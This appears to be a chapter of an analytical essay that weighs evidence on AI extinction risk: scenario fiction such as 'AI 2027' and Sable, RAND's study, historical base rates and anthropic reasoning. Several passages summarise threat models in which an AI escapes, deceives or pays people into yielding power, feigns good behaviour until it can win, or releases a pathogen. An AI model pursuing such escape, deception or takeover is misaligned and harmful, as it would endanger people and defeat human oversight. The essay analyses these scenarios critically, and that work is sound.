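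Using a scenario to raise a probability causes the most trouble, because a story is not an observation. A skilled writer can produce a gripping account of human extinction whether or not AI is dangerous, so the existence of such an account has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The account can still justify changing an estimate if it reveals something the forecaster had overlooked. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% reads about a route to extinction she had never considered, investigates it, and gives it a probability of 0.5%. She should then raise her estimate to 1.5% at most. The 0.5% has to rest on evidence about the steps along the route, not on how vivid the story was.

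### Why added detail persuades

Vividness strongly affects how people judge scenarios. Each added detail is one more thing that has to be true, so adding detail can never make a scenario more probable. People often judge the more detailed version to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. When another group was asked which statement they would bet on to win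 $10, 56% made the same mistake. In a version that asked people to rate each statement's probability, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it too.

Tversky and Kahneman then tested forecasts by asking 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half of the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The geometric means of their estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although the first description covers floods from any cause, including an earthquake in California.

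Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, the psychologists put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension, and their average was 0.47%. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate.

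The analysts' answers can reasonably be defended, because each analyst saw only one version and so did not contradict himself. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had not thought about. But the two averages can't both be right. If an invasion followed by a suspension has a 0.47% chance, a suspension from any cause must have at least that. The experiment doesn't show whether the group with the scenario guessed too high or the group without it guessed too low. This defence doesn't apply to the students' answers about Linda, because those students had both statements in front of them.

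Supplying a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Many people at first resist the claim that AI could kill everyone because they can't see why it would want to. A story that supplies a reason removes that obstacle, but readers may then believe the story more strongly than the reason justifies.

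Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. They warned of the conjunction fallacy, and also that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A story about an AI system's successful takeover has this fault because it leaves out the small accidents that could expose the plot. A story in which a company notices a dangerous system, switches it off and fixes it has the same fault.

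One safeguard is to estimate how likely the outcome is before reading the story. Another is to think in whole numbers, which Tversky and Kahneman found makes the fallacy much less common. A reader can ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures everyone dies, and then in how many of those it happens the way the story describes. This makes it much harder to give a larger number for the second question than for the first.

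### "AI 2027" and Sable

Yudkowsky knew about this danger long before he co-wrote a book that includes a story. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In another essay, from 2007, he warned against generalising from fictional evidence, for example by citing the *Terminator* films in an argument about what AI will do. Film-makers choose events that make a good film, whether the robots in it are hostile or friendly, so a person who recalls a film as if it were a past case is mistaking an author's choice for an observation.

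"AI 2027", a story published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has reached many readers. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written reports inside OpenAI about how the race for human-level AI might unfold, worked on it with Eli Lifland, a researcher with a record of accurate forecasts. In the story, as *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) summarises it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI system to automate programming and uses each version to speed up work on the next. In one ending the AI systems kill everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control.

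The other story is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company trains an AI called Sable, which escapes, acquires money and human helpers, releases an engineered disease and eventually wipes out humanity.

Critics object to both "AI 2027" and the Sable story. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* quotes Gary Marcus, who found "AI 2027" vivid enough to remind him of a thriller but thought it lacked the probabilities a serious forecast needs. It also describes an analysis by the blogger titotal, who found that the forecasters had set important numbers in their model of AI progress, including how fast growth would speed up, without testing them against data. The Sable story is among the fictional passages that the Mechanize founders objected to.

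"AI 2027" replies that writing out a whole future exposes questions that a general discussion would miss, and that dated predictions let others check who was right. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, also wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted American controls on exports of AI chips and the practice of having models reason step by step. This record is a reason to take his forecasts of the next few years of technical progress seriously. It is much weaker support for the ending of "AI 2027", because none of the events he predicted correctly involved AI systems overpowering people.

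The title also misled people about what the authors believed. When they published the story, their forecasts had 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to reach or exceed human level, but most of them expected it to happen somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of eight other years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year but still has an 80% chance of being wrong.

Thomas Larsen, another co-author, is less cautious in conversation. When CNN asked whether he had any doubts that the current path leads to superintelligence, he said it would happen unless people took deliberate steps to stop it, according to Scripps News. A scenario cannot justify that confidence. Larsen has also worked on a second report, "AI 2040", which includes a future where countries agree on how to develop AI and people settle in space, but machines still eventually take over. Because the same people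 wrote both reports with many of the same assumptions, the second report adds little evidence that this ending is likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as one of many possible illustrations and say that the real events would differ. If readers accept this, the story can help explain how an AI system with no body might affect the world. Their critics could fairly reply that a long story will make extinction feel more likely whatever its preface says, as the experiments on forecasters suggest.

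Pointing out that the Sable story is far-fetched doesn't refute the book either. A story with twenty details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about a 1% chance of happening exactly as told, but most of those details could change without altering the ending, because the story is only one route to it. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, cites both "AI 2027" and the book as accounts of a sudden catastrophe, and adds that people could also lose power gradually.

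Real incidents can make individual steps of a scenario more plausible. The attack on Hugging Face made it easier to believe that AI agents could get around their isolation, but the final steps of the Sable story, including the disease, are as speculative as before.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, wrote with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. As Vermeer recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they then tried to prove themselves wrong. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not a collapse of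 society. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to.

They examined three routes, and reached a different conclusion about each.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they thought some people would probably survive and might rebuild the population. According to CityNews, the team also judged that existing safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if it gained unauthorised access.

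**Pathogens.** The team could not tell whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that a pandemic would miss some people. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. An attacker would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

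**Geoengineering** means deliberately altering the climate. The RAND team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, but that gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear what part AI would play.

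So the hypothesis held for nuclear weapons but was in doubt for the other two routes. The team also acknowledged that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a greatly reduced population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A reader told only that each route is difficult could miss both points.

Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. He thinks an attempt would fail if any were missing, but also that somebody could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction by AI would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is not absurd to say it could happen.

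Some press accounts make the result sound more reassuring than this. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the RAND team accepted that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be ruled out. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what Vermeer himself wrote.

The same column quotes a more recent remark by Vermeer, that predictions of extinction by AI pass for quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies". He says each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. That fairly describes a bare figure such as 10%, but not every argument behind the figures. Researchers can test some of the assumptions, such as whether agents will get round their isolation. A confident prediction that humanity would survive is also a prophecy in the same sense, because nobody can yet test how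 a future system would cope with the obstacles that Vermeer's team identified.

The RAND study is most useful for planning. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would make humanity safer even if no AI system ever turned against it.

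### What a failed search can show

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, rejects the study's reassuring tone. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it points out that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should keep to the three routes its team examined. The team was in effect trying to predict what something much more intelligent than themselves would do.

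How strongly a failed search counts against the existence of a route to extinction depends on how likely the searchers were to find one if it existed. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists, and then hears that a team has looked and found none. If the team had a 90% chance of finding an existing route, he should lower his probability to about 9%. If they had only a 30% chance, because the route depends on science that nobody has discovered yet, he should lower it only to about 41%. Three people searching three areas were probably closer to the second case.

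The Observatory's point doesn't apply equally to all of RAND's findings. If RAND is right that the world's existing warheads could not kill everyone, that limit also holds for a superintelligence, at least until someone builds more warheads. The finding that AI could not get past existing safeguards is different, because it depends on how clever the attacker is. The objection that a superintelligence would find a way is therefore stronger against the finding about safeguards than the one about warheads.

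One reader of the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, but the reply doesn't contain one. The possibility of an undiscovered route to extinction isn't evidence that one exists, so the reply weakens RAND's reassurance without giving a reason to think that extinction is likely.

The Observatory's better argument is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory before they control it. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system might likewise frighten, deceive or pay people into giving up power, and could then choose when and how to kill them. On this view, RAND studied the wrong task, because taking control requires far less killing than extinction does.

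The comparison leaves out that in 1940 the German army was inside the Netherlands and winning, and that the bombing ended resistance that was already failing. An AI system would first have to acquire something equivalent to that army. On the other hand, the occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, and if an AI system controlled the whole world, there would be nobody outside to defeat it. Another commenter accused the Observatory of changing the question, because RAND had set out to study extinction. That was RAND's question, but a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died afterwards, and RAND's study doesn't assess how hard that would be to bring about.

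RAND's first requirement, the goal of causing extinction, is open to a related objection. Soares told CNN that escaped AI systems would not need to be malevolent. If they wanted to run more computers and didn't care about people, he said, they would by default transform the world into a state that we couldn't survive. Extinction would then be a side effect. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, but answering Soares would require studying a fourth scenario, in which machines expand their own industry until people have nowhere to live.

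### How much detail to ask for

This brings back the disagreement between Soares, who thinks the details are beside the point, and Eric Xing, who wants a chain of physical evidence. Soares does offer details when asked. In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, he suggests that an AI might create its own organisms in an automated laboratory, or that robots able to build factories and more robots would eventually stop needing us. But he regards these as examples. He worries about a system that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons of its own.

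Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such remarks overlook how hard it is to make a new pathogen. He compares it to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. Getting the materials is another obstacle. He says designs for chemical weapons are available online, but few people make the weapons because laws, police and supply controls prevent it. Heidy Khlaaf similarly notes that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to be carried in on a USB drive.

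Soares doesn't have to name the weapon, just as someone who bets on a good chess program doesn't have to name its moves. But the chess bet is safe because the program has a record of past games, and Soares has no comparable record. He would have to show that a system able to improve itself would soon become far more capable than people, and that this capability would overcome physical as well as intellectual obstacles. The second point needs more support than he gives it. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, and if an experiment fails for a reason that no theory predicts, it has to run another.

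Researchers could gather evidence on this by giving successive AI models the same harmless laboratory project, such as improving an industrial enzyme, and counting how many experiments fail before each model succeeds. If the number fell sharply with every new model, Xing's Lego comparison would look weaker. If it hardly changed, Soares would have to explain why superintelligence would be different.

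The rarity of home-made chemical weapons is evidence about human criminals, who fear arrest and seldom want to kill everyone. Xing, too, would need grounds for thinking that the same controls would stop an adversary that could run thousands of copies of itself and recruit people who didn't know what they were helping with. Stuxnet helps his side less than it may seem to, because the worm did reach its target once somebody carried it in. He would also have to show that the chain of evidence he wants could be complete in time for a legislature to use it.

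Legislators have a practical reason to prefer Xing's standard, because a law has to specify what people must do, and a described route shows where a law could block it. Checking orders for dangerous biological materials would obstruct a plan that uses a virus, but not one that uses robots. If Soares is right that a superintelligence would find another way, narrow rules can't protect anyone from it, and the only measure left is to stop people from building it. That measure would require the greatest sacrifice, so it needs the strongest evidence. Because Soares declines to give details, his argument depends more on his general premises about how capable such a system would become and what goals it would have.

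## What history can show

Soares's premises concern a kind of system that nobody has built, so many people look to the past for stronger evidence. Humanity has survived ice ages, plagues and eight decades of nuclear weapons, and that record, unlike a scenario, consists of real events. How much we can infer from it depends on its length and on whether the danger in question existed throughout.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

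Suppose that natural hazards such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases give humanity the same small chance, *r*, of dying out every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving *t* years in a row is 1 − *r* multiplied by itself *t* times. When *r* is small, this is very close to

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*rt*)

where e is a constant, about 2.718.

Fossils from Ethiopia show that our species is about 200,000 years old. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) put that age into the formula. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, *rt* would be about 14, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, *rt* would be 2.3 and the chance would be one in ten. They conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes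 is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

The one in a million is the probability that we would have survived if the rate was that high. The probability that the rate was that high also depends on a prior. Survival was almost certain if the rate was close to zero, so the record favours a near-zero rate over 1 in 14,000 by a likelihood ratio of about a million. Someone who initially thought the high rate a thousand times more probable than the near-zero one should now think it a thousand times less probable. The ratio is only 10 against a rate of 1 in 87,000, so someone with the same prior odds for that rate should still think it more probable than a near-zero one.

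A longer record gives a tighter bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues lower it from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000 by counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, though this assumes that the earliest humans faced much the same hazards as we do. If the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average.

The bound is also consistent with the paper's evidence from other species. The highest extinction rate it cites for mammals is 1.8 species per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Volcanoes are harder to reconcile with the bound, since one estimate has very large eruptions happening every 17,000 years. If each had been likely to kill everyone, we would probably not be here. But humans lived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have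 found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

None of this covers nuclear weapons or AI. A long record of surviving older hazards is almost no evidence about how dangerous a new one is. In the formula, *t* starts when the hazard appears. For AI systems more capable than people, *t* is still zero, so the chance of having survived them so far is 100% whatever *r* is, and we can't infer from our survival whether *r* is high or low.

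The bound is still useful for testing claims that combine nature with technology. Suppose somebody says that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. For that to be true, modern conditions such as air travel must have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural hazards together could have been before, or 870 times on the tightest bound. Anyone who makes the claim has to explain what caused that increase.

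Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, his odds imply that the chance of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes. But this comparison relies on Kennedy's guess and an assumed fraction, so it is much weaker than the bound.

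### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

Nuclear weapons have their own record, but it is short. According to The Straits Times' *Nagasaki warns of risk of nuclear war 81 years after A-bomb* (2026), Nagasaki is still the last place to have suffered a nuclear attack. The table gives the chance of going 81 years without another attack at several constant yearly rates of attack.

| Yearly chance of a nuclear attack | Chance of 81 years without one |
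|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

Statisticians often reject a rate if the observed record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring under it, and call this 95% confidence. By that standard, the record since 1945 rules out only rates above about 3.7% a year. It barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, because it is only about twice as likely under the lower rate.

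Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are compatible with an annual risk of either 1% or 1 in 100 million. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that at 1% a year, a child born today would have a worse-than-even chance of getting through an 85-year life without a nuclear war. He would consider a risk of 1 in 100 million a year acceptable, and compares it to the risk of an extinction-level asteroid.

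Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, written during Russia's war in Ukraine, goes further and argues that counting past nuclear wars is definitely not useful, because there have been so few. It quotes the economist Alain Enthoven, who told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The record is too short to support a precise estimate, but the table shows that it can still refute an extreme one. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 10% a year, the odds of avoiding one for this long would have been about 1 in 5,000.

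The annual risk of nuclear war has almost certainly not been constant. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban crisis, Russia's war on Ukraine in 2022, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, the first time two nuclear-armed states attacked each other on a large scale with aircraft, missiles and drones. If Kennedy's estimate of one in three was right for 1962 and every other year had carried no risk, the average over the 81 years would be about 0.4% a year. That average would overstate the risk in an ordinary year and understate it by much more in another crisis like the Cuban one.

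So counting crises may be more informative than counting years, but there are fewer of them. At the same 95% standard, four crises without a nuclear attack rule out only a constant chance of attack above 53% per crisis. Brookings notes that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the danger in 1962 at 1 in 100. The peaceful outcome favours Bundy's figure over Kennedy's by only 1.5 to 1. For 2022, Bunn cites an estimate by US agencies of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian ground forces did not reach Crimea, so the lack of a nuclear attack does little to test that estimate.

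### Histories that leave no historians

Anyone able to study the historical record will find no past case of a hazard that killed everyone, because such an event would have left nobody to study it. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we underestimate the worst natural dangers because we can only observe a past that we survived. Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and intelligent life survives on 50 of them. It also survives on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of these 550 planets, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

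The deadlier the event, the larger the discrepancy between its rate estimated from history and its true rate. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events certain to extinguish humanity. They call the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow. No geologist could find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have prevented humans from being here to look. The absence of such a crater therefore doesn't show that such objects are rare. The bias should affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars wherever scientists rely on traces left on Earth.

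The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it leaves out half of the evidence. His point is easier to see with a longer record. Suppose an observer looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption. She wonders whether her planet is violent, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, or quiet, with a chance of 1 in 11. Life survives a tenth of eruptions on either kind of planet. If there were 100,000 planets of each kind to begin with, the expected numbers would be:

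| | Violent | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,103 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Survivors on violent planets tend to see a misleadingly calm past. About 39% of them find exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of survivors on quiet planets, so given that the observer survived, a single eruption favours the violent kind by about 4 to 1. But a quiet planet is 281 times as likely to have survivors. Together, these figures put the odds at more than 70 to 1 that her planet is quiet, so the frequency in her own records, 1 in 11, was a fair guide.

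The dispute is about whether an observer may count her own survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Those who think she may not compare her to somebody fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones. Thomas replies that the answer depends on why the net has large holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have found it dead, so she can treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A geologist on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion, since the only extra thing he knows is that he is the geologist and not the Martian.

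Thomas admits that his argument depends on contested views about how people should reason from facts about who and where they are. His advice would also lead the inhabitants of the 54 violent planets to the wrong conclusion. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) observes that Bayesian methods have never guaranteed a good answer from every possible set of data. These problems are unusual because somebody may really have the misleading data.

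The dispute matters little for the 200,000-year bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that humans might need a long time to develop science, so that any scientist would find a long human past however dangerous nature was. They modelled this in several ways, and in the simplest model, correcting for it changes their bounds by less than a factor of two. If nature had been very dangerous, the few species to develop science would mostly have done so early and would see a short past. The bound fails only if science almost never arrives early. They find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake.

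*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) estimates how often cosmic events destroy whole regions of space. It tries to avoid relying on our survival by using the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. This method gives a typical interval of more than 2.5 billion years between events. Thomas uses survival directly and gets 4.5 billion years, so both estimates are reassuring.

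The anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only study histories that left survivors, has little effect on the nuclear record. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, people would survive to record the other 999.

### Which past cases to count

Estimating a probability from history requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases in which to count how often the event occurred. The frequency in that set is called the base rate. Choosing the reference class was already difficult for nuclear weapons. If 1945 is included, nuclear attacks occurred in one year out of 82, or about 1.2%. But in 1945 only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate, so it is doubtful whether that year belongs with the others.

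In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. They describe a scale of how well past cases support an estimate. Coin tosses are at one end, because past results are a very reliable guide. Car accidents come next, where different sets of data might change an estimate by 20%, followed by political events, where the choice of cases is much more open. They put AI extinction beyond the end of the scale. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

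Tetlock, whom they quote, is more hopeful about forecasting events that look unique. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. There are past cases of each, and Tetlock would apply the same approach to surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

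These views conflict less if one asks about a single step instead of the whole claim. A class of failed negotiations can help with the Greek case because the same pressures operate in other negotiations. No such class exists for AI killing everyone, but one may exist for some of Carlsmith's premises. For example, many past cases, including Challenger, bear on whether companies release a profitable product after their own engineers have warned against it. The weakest step is the one in which a system overcomes everyone who tries to stop it. That step has no precedent, and good base rates for the other steps don't provide a probability for it.

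Scientists can extrapolate the risk from large asteroids because they have data on smaller impacts and can check the result against other evidence. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know that larger ones are rarer. As a simplified rule, asteroids ten times as wide hit a hundredth as often. Asteroids at least one kilometre wide hit about once every 500,000 years, so those at least ten kilometres wide should hit about once every 50 million years. The one that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about that size and fell 66 million years ago, which is consistent with this estimate. Astronomers can also check the estimate separately by using telescopes to count the large asteroids still in orbit.

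Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones works because they obey the same laws, differ mainly in size, and don't respond to anything people do, although the calculation can still rest on a mistaken theory. Extrapolating to extinction from AI incidents that cost money or kill people would require assuming that the largest event is a bigger version of the small ones. The estimate could be too low if Carlsmith is right that a power-seeking system might behave well until it could win, or too high if people learn from each failure and correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the asteroid method doesn't carry over to AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government.

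### Plagues and fallen states

Some past disasters killed a larger share of people than any in living memory. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, but monarchies, courts, universities and the Church survived, as did the techniques of farming and building. This is evidence against the view that a disaster must bring down civilisation if it kills one person in five, as the engineered virus in the first section would.

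The strength of that evidence, as with any analogy, depends on which causes the two cases share, which known differences might change the result, and which unknowns could matter. The plague and the virus share a cause, the sudden loss of workers and officials to a contagious disease. We have the advantage of vaccines and an understanding of infection. But most medieval Europeans grew food near where they lived, whereas a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and deliveries from distant suppliers. Nobody knows how long a national grid would run if a fifth of its engineers died within a few months and many of the others stayed at home. The Black Death therefore shows that a society can survive such losses, but it does not establish that a modern society would.

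Fallen states are a larger sample, but the literature on them uses "collapse" in several senses. *The risk of climate ruin* quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, and the geographer Jared Diamond, who also counts a drastic fall in population. By these definitions the Western Roman Empire, the Maya and the Khmer Empire all collapsed, usually over decades. Civilisational collapse, as defined in the first section, would have to happen over most of the world. None of these cases came near that, because people elsewhere carried on as before.

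Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has tried to replace a few famous cases with a systematic list of state lifespans over the past 5,000 years. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, says the list covers 300 states, while the description of Kemp's book on the library service Hoopla gives more than 440. Kemp finds that a state's risk of ending rises during its first 200 years and then stays high. He also complains that earlier writers picked emotive examples, often from islands. One of the best known was Diamond's account of Easter Island, which held that the inhabitants destroyed their own society by felling its trees. Wismayer says later research has debunked it.

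The lifespans of past societies give a base rate for one society ending while others carried on. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* gives a median of about 200 years for premodern societies, which would mean a yearly risk of about 0.35% for each society if the risk were constant. This is not the yearly risk that world civilisation will collapse, because that would require many societies to fail together. Estimating that risk requires knowing whether societies fail for shared reasons and whether one failure makes the next more likely. Ancient states are a poor guide to this because most of them had little to do with one another, whereas modern ones share supply chains, banks and computer networks.

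According to the publisher's summary of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, collapse often turned out better for ordinary people than for the richest 1%, but a collapse of today's global system would probably last longer and be worse than earlier ones. The first claim comes from the historical record, but the second depends on how the present differs from that record, so it needs separate evidence. Even the first is hard to establish, because rulers left stone buildings and inscriptions, while most people's belongings rotted.

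With better records, researchers can ask more specific questions, such as whether societies lose resilience before they transform. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used yearly evidence of building activity and climate over eight centuries in what is now the southwestern United States. They found that societies had become less resilient before four of the five major transformations they studied. If the pattern holds elsewhere, researchers could watch for it today. So far, the evidence comes from five events in one region, among farming societies that took no part in global trade.

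These cases are even further from extinction. As *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Every past disaster missed some places. That is a good reason to expect the next natural disaster to miss some too, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an attack by an adversary that is looking for those places.

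### Warnings that came to nothing

Sceptics also cite past predictions of disaster that failed. In 1910 some newspaper readers feared that gas in the tail of Halley's Comet would poison them, but the Earth passed by unharmed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines occurred in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he had predicted.

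A list of failed predictions of extinction can't contain a success, since nobody would be alive to add one. The list is still evidence, for the reason Thomas gives, but its weight depends on how confident the predictions were. One failure refutes a prediction of certain extinction. But if 20 people had each warned of a separate 10% chance of extinction, and all had been right about the odds, humanity would still have had a 12% chance of surviving all 20 dangers. With 50 such warnings the chance would fall to 0.5%, and we could reasonably infer that people who say 10% tend to exaggerate.

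Anyone who uses the list to argue against a new warning must also show that the warning belongs on it. People feared the comet because of a poison that was far too thin to hurt anyone, as a chemist could have worked out at the time. Ehrlich assumed that existing trends would continue and underestimated how much farmers could increase their harvests. His mistake is a fair comparison for a forecaster who assumes that today's AI will grow steadily more dangerous while people do nothing about it, but it is less relevant to an argument that doesn't rely on such a trend.

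The collection should also include warnings of smaller disasters, because some of those came true, such as Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle's seals. The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Programmers had warned that many systems would fail when the date changed, companies and governments spent years repairing them, and little went wrong. Whether the warning was a false alarm or a success depends on how much would have gone wrong without the repairs. Comparing organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that didn't would give better evidence of this than the low number of failures overall.

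### Evolution and the training of AI

The most disputed historical comparison in the debate over AI is between training and evolution. Developers train a model by gradient descent. They measure how far its output is from the one they want, adjust each of its internal numbers, or parameters, slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Natural selection similarly preserves traits that help animals leave more offspring.

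Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution and AI training both select for results and leave the motives behind them to chance. Our ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, so evolution gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which later led people to invent ice cream. Someone who knew only that evolution rewards reproduction could not easily have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI system's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

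Barnett and colleagues agree that evolution and gradient descent both repeatedly adjust something towards a goal, but say the similarity more or less ends there. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the model directly. Evolution is therefore like someone who designs a training program, leaves it to train a network, and is surprised by the result. They think upbringing is a closer comparison, and one in which you do get what you train for. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

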